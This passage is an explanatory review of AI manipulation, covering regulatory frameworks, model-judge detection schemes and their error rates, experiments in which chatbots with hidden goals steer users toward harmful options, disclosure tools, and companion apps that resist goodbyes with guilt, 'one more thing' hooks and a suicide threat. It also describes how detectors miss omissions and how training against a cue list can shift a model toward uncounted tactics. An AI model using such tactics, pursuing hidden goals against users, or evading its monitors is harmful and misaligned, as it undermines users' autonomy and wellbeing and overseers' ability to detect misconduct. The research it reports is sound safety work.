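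Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework instead sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company takes further precautions. Version 3, from September 2025, added a level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. The framework does not set out how Google's models should talk to a client about her contract, and a model could behave exactly as in case G and still be well below this level.

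| Framework | What it mainly governs | Closest philosophical account |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Conduct, if it leads to serious harm | Making deliberation worse |
| Code of Practice | What a model enables, at scale | Influence in a broad sense |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Conduct | Concealed strategic action |
| Anthropic's constitution | Conduct | Trickery, with elements of hidden influence |
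| Google DeepMind's framework | Capability, judged by possible outcomes | Influence in a broad sense |

These differences matter when someone reports that a model "is manipulative". A model that is very good at changing people's minds but never omits a relevant fact could worry Google DeepMind's evaluators while following OpenAI's rule. A model that tries to make every customer feel guilty and persuades none of them would break Anthropic's rule without coming near Google DeepMind's threshold.

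### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

In his 2025 book on manipulation, Sunstein defends a right not to be manipulated. He roughly defines manipulation as influence that fails to respect people's capacity to reflect. A ban on everything that fits this definition would be far too broad and might criminalize an emotional film trailer. He therefore recommends that lawmakers begin with the worst practices, especially those that take people's money or time without their real consent, which he compares to theft. Typical examples are hidden fees and subscriptions that are very hard to cancel.

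Under this approach, the law needs only an approximate definition of manipulation, because specific rules decide cases by setting out what businesses may not do. The definition explains what the forbidden practices have in common and helps lawmakers recognise new ones. A rule against hidden fees, for example, would be clear even if philosophers still disagreed about whether nagging is manipulation.

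Sunstein's right would protect people from small losses that Article 5 does not cover. If the software in case G had added a hidden €40 fee to each contract, a rule against hidden fees would apply from the first client. It would not apply to the omission of the rival or to the guilt trip, because the client knows what she is paying and agrees to it. Lawmakers could add rules against those tactics too, but they would have to think of them first. That is a serious limitation with software that learns by trial and error, since it may find a tactic nobody has thought of. Article 5's general wording could cover such a tactic as soon as it appeared, if it caused enough harm.

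## Detecting manipulative tactics in AI conversations

Whether a regulator is applying Article 5 or a company is checking its own model, somebody has to find the manipulative tactics in real conversations. A popular chatbot produces far more of these than people could read. Researchers have therefore built labelling schemes for a model judge, which is a language model instructed to label the output of another model. Building a scheme takes five steps:

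1. Choose a concept of manipulation.
2. List observable cues that suggest it.
3. Write instructions for recognising each cue.
4. Have people or a model judge apply the instructions.
5. Check whether the labellers agree.

### From a definition to a list of cues

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues took the first two steps in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). They count a system's output as manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in a way that is likely both to change or reinforce what users believe, prefer or do and to make their decisions less autonomous or less sound. The definition does not require the manipulation to succeed. It also does not mention intention, so it can cover case G, where software learns its tactics from training.

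A loss of autonomy is not visible in a transcript, so the researchers next listed six mechanisms of persuasion and 37 features of AI systems that contribute to them. They ranked the mechanisms by their risk of process harm.

| Mechanism | Examples of features | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Claiming to be human; fake expertise | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Stirring up guilt or fear; gaslighting; threats | Higher |
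| Trust and rapport | Politeness; flattery; agreeing with users' mistakes | Intermediate |
| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I"; simulating emotions | Intermediate |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Anchoring; framing; cherry-picking | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user; adapting to the user's views or mood | Lower |

Many of these features are harmless on their own. Politeness builds trust, which can make people more receptive to both good and bad advice. El-Sayed and colleagues also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, because one conversation often contains both. A fitness coach might cite sound evidence for exercise and then shame a client about her body.

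A labeller needs a shorter list. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) consulted outside experts and kept eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency or scarcity, pressure to conform, maligning an out-group, making users doubt the people and institutions around them, and making users doubt their own perception. The list does not include cherry-picking, the feature that matches the omitted rival in case B.

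The wording of the instructions also matters. Under these definitions, an appeal to fear has to exaggerate or invent a danger. An appeal to guilt only has to make someone feel that they have done wrong, or would do wrong by not acting, even if the guilt is deserved. Reminding the adviser's client of a promise to stay could therefore count as an appeal to guilt, while an accurate warning about a cancellation fee would not count as an appeal to fear. Neither is necessarily manipulation on Noggle's trickery account.

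### Do the labellers agree?

Akbulut and colleagues first tested their judge on clear examples that two to five academic experts had labelled. The judge was 94.8% accurate. Of the replies it flagged, 92.8% contained the cue (precision), and it caught 93.8% of the cues (recall).

They then collected up to 100 harder replies for each cue, all of which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and asked two people to label each one. Accuracy fell to 57.3% and precision to 69.9%. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary conversations because the harder set contained no obviously clean replies, but they show how much the first result depended on clear examples.

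Experts also labelled a small number of the harder replies. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when labellers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and ordinary raters.

A simple percentage can hide poor agreement. Suppose two people read the same 100 replies and each marks five as appeals to guilt, but only one reply is marked by both. They agree on 92 replies, mostly because both left them unmarked, yet alpha is only about 0.16.

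Akbulut and colleagues infer from the comparison that the judge identifies the cues more consistently than ordinary raters do, though conservatively. They may be right, but agreement of 0.15 is still close to chance. Low agreement is less surprising in a small sample of difficult cases, though people most need a definition for such cases.

### When most alarms are false

Even a good judge will produce mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. Suppose 1% of replies are manipulative, and a judge catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 replies, 100 are manipulative, and the judge flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of the 585 flagged replies, or about 15%, are manipulative.

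| Share of replies that are manipulative | Correctly flagged, per 10,000 | Wrongly flagged, per 10,000 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

These error rates are realistic. If the three figures for Google DeepMind's judge on clear examples describe a single pooled set, then about 39% of the set contained the cue and the judge wrongly flagged nearly 5% of the rest. If the error rates stayed the same but only 1% of replies contained the cue, the judge's precision would fall from 93% to about 17%.

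Reducing false alarms would help much more than reducing misses. In the example, even if the judge caught every manipulative reply, only 17% of the replies it flagged would be manipulative. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise that share to about 65%.

False alarms also inflate the total. The judge in the example flags 5.85% of replies, nearly six times the true rate. A company that knew the error rates could correct for this. If *p* is the true share, the judge flags 0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*), so *p* = (0.0585 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.01. But a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If that rate were really 4% instead of 5%, the same 5.85% would mean that about 2.2% of replies were manipulative.

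### Film scripts, interface tricks and hidden goals

*MentalManip* (2024), by Wang and colleagues, uses human dialogue from film scripts. Annotators marked its 4,000 exchanges for manipulation, for 11 techniques such as denial and playing the victim, and for the weakness the speaker exploited. They agreed moderately on whether an exchange was manipulative, with a kappa (another measure that corrects for chance) of about 0.6. Models of the time, including GPT-4 Turbo, struggled with the task, but that result is now dated. A more lasting problem is the source material, because screenwriters usually want the audience to notice when a character is scheming, while the developer of a manipulative chatbot would not want users to notice.

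*DarkBench* (2025), by Kran and colleagues, borrows from research on dark patterns in websites and apps. It sends models 660 standalone prompts designed to bring out six such patterns. These include favouring the developer's own products, encouraging users to keep talking, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text while rewriting it. Three model judges labelled the replies of 14 models and found the targeted pattern in 48% of them on average. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are out of date. One of the six patterns is producing harmful content, which most philosophers would not call manipulation.

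*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines 15 manipulative strategies in three groups, drawing on research about gaslighting, sycophancy and the board game Diplomacy. The groups overlap only partly with Hassan's BITE components.

| CogManip group | Strategies | Nearest BITE component |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive and informational | Fabrication, fake authority, doubling down, denying facts, obfuscation, blaming the user's perspective | Information and thought |
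| Affective | Agreeing with users' errors, excessive empathy or flattery, false urgency, creating dependency, emotional blackmail | Emotion |
| Strategic | Bluffing, feigned concessions, tactical deception, feigned neutrality | Information, where it covers lying |
| No equivalent | – | Behaviour |

A chatbot can't control anyone's sleep or clothing in a short conversation, so it makes sense that nothing in CogManip corresponds to behaviour.

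The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios about emotional support, unclear rules, civic issues, shopping and life planning. GPT-4o played the user in four-turn conversations with 13 models, then scored each of the 13,000 conversations from 0 to 10 on every manipulative strategy. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although its general ability is similar. Excessive empathy or flattery, tactical deception and feigned neutrality were the most common strategies, while doubling down and denying facts never appeared.

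These scores do not measure how often the models manipulate people unprompted. Yue and colleagues gave every model a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and told it never to mention the goal. Tactical deception and feigned neutrality consist largely of concealing a goal, so the instructions must have produced some of what the judge found.

The judge's instructions also pushed the scores up. Under them, a single extra sentence of empathy could count as manipulation, and the judge was supposed to find as many strategies as possible in each turn and not give a zero lightly. A total of 30 could therefore come from four strong strategies or ten weak ones.

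Fourteen people also scored 1,680 of the conversations. After adjusting for the annotators' very different scoring habits, Yue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.459 between human scores and the judge's. They call this strong evidence of consistency. The correlation is far better than chance, but one set of scores accounts for only about 21% of the variation in the other. Two people scored each conversation, but the researchers do not report how well those two agreed, so it is hard to know whether the judge is poor or the strategies are too vague for anyone to score reliably.

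One experiment suggests that the judge sometimes scores cautious wording as manipulation. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for emotional blackmail and dependency fell, but those for obfuscation, tactical deception and feigned neutrality rose. Yue and colleagues think the rise may reflect careful wording more than harmful manipulation.

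They also report that the simulated users resisted less when manipulation scores were higher, with a correlation of −0.89. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the same judge rated both manipulation and resistance, and the instructions gave the simulated user a 30–60% chance of wavering whenever the assistant targeted a weakness.

### Can one message show isolation or dependence?

Four turns are too few for anything like case F, in which the adviser isolates his client over two years. Two schemes from 2026 are about relationships.

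*Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) bases its labels partly on Stark's work on coercive control. The labels include isolation, exclusivity, identity deception and moving a target to a private channel. The danger it studies differs from case F because the AI system helps its user manipulate somebody else. Half of its 110 prompts come from would-be manipulators and half from possible victims.

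The researchers tested an agent running Llama 3.2, a small model that people can run on their own computers. The share of manipulators' prompts that drew harmful help from the agent was 69% when GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, but 36% when GPT-5.4 did. Three people also labelled 60 replies. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.90 on whether the agent had refused, 0.59 on whether it had offered protective advice, and 0.49 on whether it had given harmful help. The researchers did not ask them to label tactics such as isolation, so we don't know whether they would have agreed about those.

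Tan and colleagues also built a filter that blocks replies with certain labels. In one version of the test, someone asked whether a chat partner was being manipulative by saying that nobody else understood them. The reply explained what was isolating about this, and the filter blocked it because the judge labelled the explanation itself as promoting exclusivity.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, studied real conversations that 110 adults donated from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. Their labels mostly describe what the user does, and cover 14 behaviours that may point to overreliance, such as deferring to the AI's judgement about emotional matters, and 35 kinds of harm. Three to five people labelled each of the 114 conversations turn by turn, taking the surrounding dialogue into account. Median agreement (alpha) was 0.73 for the behaviours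 and 0.78 for the harms. Agreement was much higher than the Google DeepMind team found on its hard cases, perhaps because recognising that a user is asking for comfort is easier than deciding whether a reply is manipulative.

At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63% of the conversations, but in fewer than 10% of the users' turns. Only 12 conversations contained evidence of harm connected with the AI. The labels don't show who is responsible, since a user can come to depend on a companion that has done nothing manipulative.

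Nguyen and colleagues then tested three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, as detectors. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met their standard. No set-up ever detected the other two, saying that one doesn't need to talk to other people and returning compulsively to the app, but the data contained only five examples of the first and one of the second. These two behaviours are close to isolation and dependence. In the test sets, one in five turns showed the behaviour being tested, and the researchers warn that precision would be lower in real use. In the example above, if the behaviour appeared in 1% of turns instead of 20%, the share of correct flags would fall from 82% to 15%.

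A single message, such as "nobody understands you as I do", can be an attempt to isolate someone, but a labeller can't tell from it whether the person is isolated, because that depends on whom she still talks to. A user who writes "you're the only one I can talk to" might be describing their whole life or one bad evening. The adviser's remarks in case F about his client's brother may even be true. A labeller would need the earlier messages and often facts that no transcript contains.

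Nguyen and colleagues accept this, saying that detecting compulsive use may require records from many sessions and that detecting the loss of human contact may require information about a user's life offline. Their own data are limited in this way, since half of the 63 participants whose records had usable dates had histories covering a few hours at most.

Counting flags across a long conversation can help, as long as a single flag isn't enough to classify the whole conversation as manipulative. A judge with a 5% false-alarm rate and independent errors has about a 99% chance of flagging at least one of 100 innocent replies, and will flag five on average. If 20 of the 100 replies are manipulative and the judge catches 90% of those, it will flag about 22, so a threshold of 12 flags would separate the two conversations well. But this works only if the individual replies look suspicious, and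 the adviser's remarks about the brother may not.

### What the cues miss

The adviser cases show how much of a broad taxonomy a short list of cues can leave out. Suppose software behaved like the adviser in each case.

| Case | Feature in the 2024 taxonomy | One of the eight cues? |
|---|---|---|
| B: omits the cheaper rival | Cherry-picking | No |
| C: open guilt trip | Stirring up negative emotions | Yes, appeal to guilt |
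| D: calls every day | None that clearly fits | No |
| E: threatens to reveal a secret | Threats | Probably not, if the danger is real and he doesn't exaggerate it |
| F: two years of isolation and monitoring | Perhaps alienation | Perhaps doubt about the people around her |
| G: learns B and C from training | Cherry-picking and negative emotions | Only the appeal to guilt |

Adding a cue for omissions would not be enough to catch case B, because a judge that doesn't know about the rival cannot notice that it is missing. CogManip partly avoids this problem by showing the judge the reasoning that the model writes before each reply, which might include a plan to hide an alternative. But a model could leave out the rival without writing down such a plan. A more reliable test would be to give the model the rival's price, ask whether the client should renew, and see whether it mentions the price.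 This test only catches omissions that somebody has thought of in advance.

Case C has the opposite problem, because the cue is present but the guilt may be warranted. To decide whether it is, a labeller has to make a moral judgement and needs facts about the relationship that may not be in the transcript.

A cue list can also become less useful once developers train against it. Suppose the company in case G penalised appeals to guilt but kept rewarding renewals. Training would then favour whatever else raised renewals, such as not mentioning the rival. The company could report less manipulation even though its customers were no better informed.

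### Why cue lists are still useful

These are good reasons not to treat a cue count as a measure of manipulation, but counting cues can still be useful, because even a judge whose flags are usually wrong can save a great deal of work. In the base-rate example, reading 585 replies at random would turn up about six manipulative ones, while reading the 585 flagged replies would turn up 90.

A flawed judge can also be used to compare two versions of a product. If 1% of one version's replies are manipulative and 5% of the other's, the judge in the example will flag 5.85% and 9.25%. This greatly understates the relative difference but ranks the versions correctly, provided the judge has the same error rates on both. Those rates may differ if one version simply writes in a warmer style.

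El-Sayed and colleagues argue that outcomes are often hard to foresee. Advice to count calories might help one user and harm another who is already underweight. A developer who looks for manipulative tactics can act before release, without predicting what will happen to each person.

Specific cues also make disagreements easier to settle. Two people who disagree about whether a reply created false urgency can start by checking whether the deadline was real.

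How accurate a judge needs to be depends on what happens after it flags something. Nguyen and colleagues say that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should not justify drastic action. A 15% chance that a reply is manipulative is a good enough reason for a trained reviewer to read it, if users have agreed to that, but a very poor reason to cut someone off from an AI companion they value.

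## Measuring the effect of AI manipulation on people

Counting manipulative cues measures how often a system uses them (its propensity), but not how much people's beliefs or actions change after they talk to it (its efficacy). If the client in case C sees through the guilt trip and leaves, the adviser has high propensity but no efficacy.

Akbulut and colleagues, who chose the eight cues for Google DeepMind's model judge, treat propensity as a proxy for process harm, meaning harm to people's reasoning, and efficacy as a proxy for the outcome harm that may follow. Efficacy is the weaker proxy because people often change their minds harmlessly or for the better.

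### The Gemini 3 Pro experiments

The team ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments they said how far they supported a policy, and in the finance experiments they divided an imaginary sum, such as £1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. They then entered one of three arms:

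- **Cues.** Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative cues.
- **Goal only.** The model had a hidden goal but no instruction to use the cues. Its instructions forbade it to invent misinformation or deceive.
- **Cards.** There was no model. People turned over cards whose arguments mostly favoured one side.

After at least five exchanges, or after the cards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. For example, they could sign a petition, donate part of their bonus, or give up some of it for a trial of a food supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, as the researchers explained afterwards.

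The researchers measured four outcomes for each subject: a stronger version of the original belief, a switch to the opposite side, a commitment in principle (such as the petition), and a commitment of money.

| Subject | Outcomes that differed between arms | Did the cues arm beat the goal-only arm? |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Stronger belief, switched belief, petition | No |
| Finance | Stronger belief, switched belief, money | Only on stronger belief |
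| Health | Stronger belief, switched belief | Only clearly on switched belief |

In policy and finance, both AI arms beat the cards on every outcome listed, but in health, people who talked to the goal-only model were less likely to strengthen their belief than people who read the cards.

The judge checked for cues only in the policy experiments. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies in the cues arm and 8.8% in the goal-only arm. Some of these flags must be false alarms. If the judge detected 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 5% of clean replies, as in the earlier worked example, the true shares would be about 30% and 4.5%. With or without this correction, the instruction to manipulate at least tripled the share of replies containing cues, but it made no significant difference to any of the four policy outcomes.

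People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned an out-group or made them doubt the people and institutions around them. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number they tested. The model may also have appealed to fear or guilt because someone was already resisting. To test whether the cues caused these differences, researchers would have to assign individual cues at random.

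### What a comparison with cards measures

A conversation can change someone's mind for reasons other than manipulation. For instance, the model answers questions and explains things that a card mentions only briefly. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this may be why the AI arms did so well in finance. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it covers both persuasion and manipulation.

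Suppose 30 of every 100 people strengthen their belief after reading the cards, 45 after talking to the goal-only model and 47 after talking to the model with cues. The difference of 15 between the cards and the goal-only model measures everything a one-sided conversation adds to one-sided reading. The difference of 2 between the AI arms is a much better estimate of what the manipulative cues add, because both arms use the same model and topic.

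The cards also affect the result. The model had its weakest effects in health, but the health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group. Participants in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a result from one country may not hold in another.

Comparing the AI arms also has a weakness, because the goal-only model used some cues too. If each conversation had five replies and the cues were spread independently, 84% of people in the cues arm would see at least one, as would 37% in the goal-only arm. The difference between the arms would then be only about half the true effect of seeing a cue. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the cues have no effect, though it does make a very large effect unlikely.

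The comparison also tests only the effect of the cues, because both models had the hidden goal. Anyone who defines manipulation as hidden influence could say that both models manipulated everyone who did not realise the model was taking sides. Measuring the effect of the hidden goal requires a comparison with a model that has none.

### A hidden goal against an honest assistant

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) included such a model. They gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful product might be cheap at first but tie the buyer to an expensive subscription.

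Participants rated a set of options, exchanged messages with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. One version of the model had instructions to serve the user. Another was told it would earn points for steering the user to a particular harmful option. A third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral model | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
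|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 62.3% for the hidden goal and 35.8% for the neutral model. The reported effect size (Cohen's *h* of 0.68, medium to large) fits the figures in the table.

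These effects are much larger than the difference between Google DeepMind's two AI arms, partly because they are measured against a helpful adviser. The hidden-goal model did harm both by pushing bad options and by withholding the advice that led many people to the best one, much as the adviser in case B withholds the cheaper rival. The decisions were also hypothetical, and people might take more care with their own money.

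Sabour and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they conclude that a hidden objective is enough, since the list of tactics added almost nothing. Even without the list, the model had the user's personality traits and instructions to consider the user's emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. The experiment shows that naming the tactics added little for a model already told to consider vulnerabilities. When the model did have the list, it mostly used pleasant tactics. Guilt trips made up only 2.4% of its replies about purchases and 5.1% of those about emotional problems.

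In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied more ordinary requests for advice. Each of the 1,035 participants picked a question they might plausibly ask a chatbot, such as whether to start investing. They then rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. Across six conditions, GPT-4o had a harmful hidden incentive, a benign one or none, and either tailored its replies to the person or did not.

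People's ratings changed by 15.7 points on average, but this figure counts increases and decreases alike and includes the conversations with no hidden incentive. If half of a group raised their ratings by 16 points and the other half lowered theirs by 16, the average change measured this way would be 16, even though the group's average rating stayed the same.

The odds of moving towards the harmful belief are better evidence of steering. A harmful incentive doubled these odds (odds ratio 2.01), which means the probability less than doubled. If 30% of people would have moved towards the harmful belief anyway, doubling the odds raises that to about 46%.

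Shen and colleagues also used GPT-4o to apply nine scores from earlier research on detecting manipulation and persuasion, including one based on the film dialogues of *MentalManip*. Eight had almost no correlation with how much people's beliefs changed. The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation in belief change. The scores may still identify manipulation correctly, since attempts to manipulate people can fail. But a company could not use them to predict which conversations will change people's minds. This agrees with the results for Gemini.

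### When facts do the persuading

Much of the persuasion in these experiments must come from something other than guilt and fear, and information is one likely source. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) counted the fact-checkable claims that models made in political conversations. They assigned the models' prompts at random and found that the prompts that produced more claims changed people's minds more. Tailoring the arguments to the individual had only a small effect.

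Human persuaders show the same pattern. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people who made more checkable claims were more persuasive, and the number of claims accounted for much of AI's advantage over experts.

Although this looks like rational persuasion, since the target receives evidence to weigh, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. If one model makes 10 claims, 90% of them true, and another makes 25, 80% of them true, the second gives its listener 20 true claims instead of 9, but also 5 false ones instead of 1, and the listener cannot tell which are false without checking.

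Klenk judges influence by whether its method reveals reasons, and a developer who rewards persuasion without checking accuracy has made no effort to ensure that it does. Perfect accuracy would not be enough either, because 25 true claims can still leave out the one that would change the listener's mind, as in case B.

A listener might weigh each fact, or she might just be impressed by how many there are, which would be closer to the "peripheral route" in Petty and Cacioppo's theory. Researchers could test this by varying the quality of the arguments, as Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman did in 1981. If 25 weak facts persuade people as well as 25 strong ones, people are probably not weighing the facts as evidence.

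Counting manipulative cues is a poor guide to a model's effect on people, because a model could persuade them mainly with cherry-picked or mistaken facts, without using any of the cues being counted.

### Does revealing the influence protect people?

If manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue, then people who learn what is influencing them can take it into account. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested this during live conversations in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. In the study, 488 people asked for advice from a model with a harmful hidden incentive, adapted from the one in Shen and colleagues' study. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, which warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, it labelled replies that contained a manipulation tactic, and users could open a reply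 to see the relevant words highlighted, the tactic named and the hidden incentive explained.

People moved an average of 3.3 points towards the harmful belief with DISARM, compared with 15.3 points without it, a 78% reduction (Cohen's *d* of 0.50, a medium effect). People with DISARM also trusted the model's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 instead of 5.0. Only 4.6% of their messages challenged its motives, and 40.5% showed no resistance at all, so people can apparently discount advice without openly challenging it.

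This is good evidence that knowing about an influence helps people resist it. It does not show that companies can easily offer such protection, because DISARM took its labels from the manipulative model's own plan, which outsiders would not normally see. When Smith and colleagues asked another model to identify the tactics from the text, it agreed with human labellers about as often as expected by chance.

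No one used DISARM with an honest assistant, so we can't tell whether DISARM helped people recognise bad reasons or led them to discount everything the chatbot wrote. Susser and colleagues' explanation fits the first possibility much better.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave 1,500 UK adults a chatbot instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade them. They used the most effective prompt from Hackenburg and colleagues' study. Telling people that they were talking to an AI had no meaningful effect, probably because at least 98% realised it anyway. Also telling them the chatbot's purpose and instructions halved the change in their opinions.

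*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue where a random fifth of the titles were secretly "sponsored". When people used a search engine that ranked these titles higher, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% when they used a chatbot instructed to promote them. A warning and visible "Sponsored" labels reduced the chatbot figure only to 55.5%.

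| Experiment | What people learned | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | They were talking to an AI | 12.6 points | 13.1 points |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The same, plus its purpose and instructions | 12.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Smith and colleagues | Its tactics and hidden incentive | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Salvi and colleagues | Which books it was promoting | 61.2% chose one | 55.5% chose one |

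The fall of 5.7 percentage points in the book experiment was not statistically significant, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true fall could be about 12 points. The labels also revealed less than DISARM did, since they identified the promoted books but didn't explain how the chatbot would promote them. And people had little reason to resist, because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were probably about as good as the others.

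These results raise two problems for the view that manipulation must be hidden. First, disclosure weakens persuasion by facts as well as persuasion by guilt or flattery. People can reasonably trust a campaigner's facts less once they learn that he picked them to win people over, even if the facts are all true. So a weaker effect after disclosure does not prove that the influence was manipulation. Second, the 6.3 points that remained in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment might be the change that the facts justified, or a change that people could not help.

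Second, influence can still work when it is disclosed. More than half of the people who saw the "Sponsored" labels chose a promoted book, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The chatbot was less effective when the researchers told it to promote the books subtly and hide its intent, with only 40.7% of people choosing one. On the hidden-influence view, this less effective chatbot was manipulating people and the labelled one was not, at least for customers who understood the labels.

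### Companions that resist a goodbye

AI companion apps are a clearer case of open pressure. Many earn money from advertising or subscriptions, so they benefit when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations per app, exchanging four messages with the companion before saying goodbye.

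Five of the six apps used at least one of six manipulative tactics in 37.4% of their replies to a user's goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, used none, so companion apps can evidently do without these tactics.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults. Each person talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The chatbot answered with one of the replies below or an ordinary farewell, and the person could then leave or keep talking.

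| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average messages sent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 |
| Neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to answer: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 |
| Restraint: grabbing the user's arm, in a written description | 13.4% | 1.59 |
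| Ignoring the goodbye | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Ordinary farewell | – | 0.23 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer. The headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement is for the number of messages people sent after the hint of "one more thing". The increase in time was smaller, from 16 seconds to 98.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, while anger explained some of the extra messages that followed the other replies. In a sample of 250 conversations in which people wrote back, three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite. People did not stay because they were enjoying themselves, so a company would be mistaken to treat the extra messages as a sign of satisfaction.

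Customers may stop using apps that rely on the cruder tactics. In a further experiment, people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 43 after "one more thing", 70 after "I need you" and 74 after the restraint. Commercial pressure might therefore lead companies to drop the most offensive tactics but keep "one more thing", which is the most effective.

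Guilt did not explain why anyone stayed, but these people had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and guilt may matter more in a long relationship. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion. Most also shared parts of their chat histories. When one woman tried to break up with her companion, it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." Another woman decided after an exam that she no longer needed the app, but said her companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything". A man wanted to leave a different app but kept going back because the companions' moving faces seemed so lifelike.

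The companion that threatened suicide was a character that another user had based on a mentally ill figure in a book, so the threat may have come as much from the character as from the company's design. Chen and Hiniker also recruited some participants because they had posted about their relationships online. Their interviews cannot be used to estimate how often such things happen, but they describe experiences that the experiments could not ethically reproduce. Researchers could not deliberately expose people to the kind of significant harm required for the EU's ban on manipulative AI to apply.

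The suicide threat is also a hard case for anyone who hopes disclosure will protect people. The woman knew that her companion was not a real person and could see exactly what the threat was meant to achieve, yet it still frightened her. Susser and colleagues could reply that something important remained hidden, such as why the software responds to a break-up in this way. Explaining that might have helped her, but we can't learn this from the DISARM experiment because its participants exchanged at most ten messages with a chatbot that was new to them.
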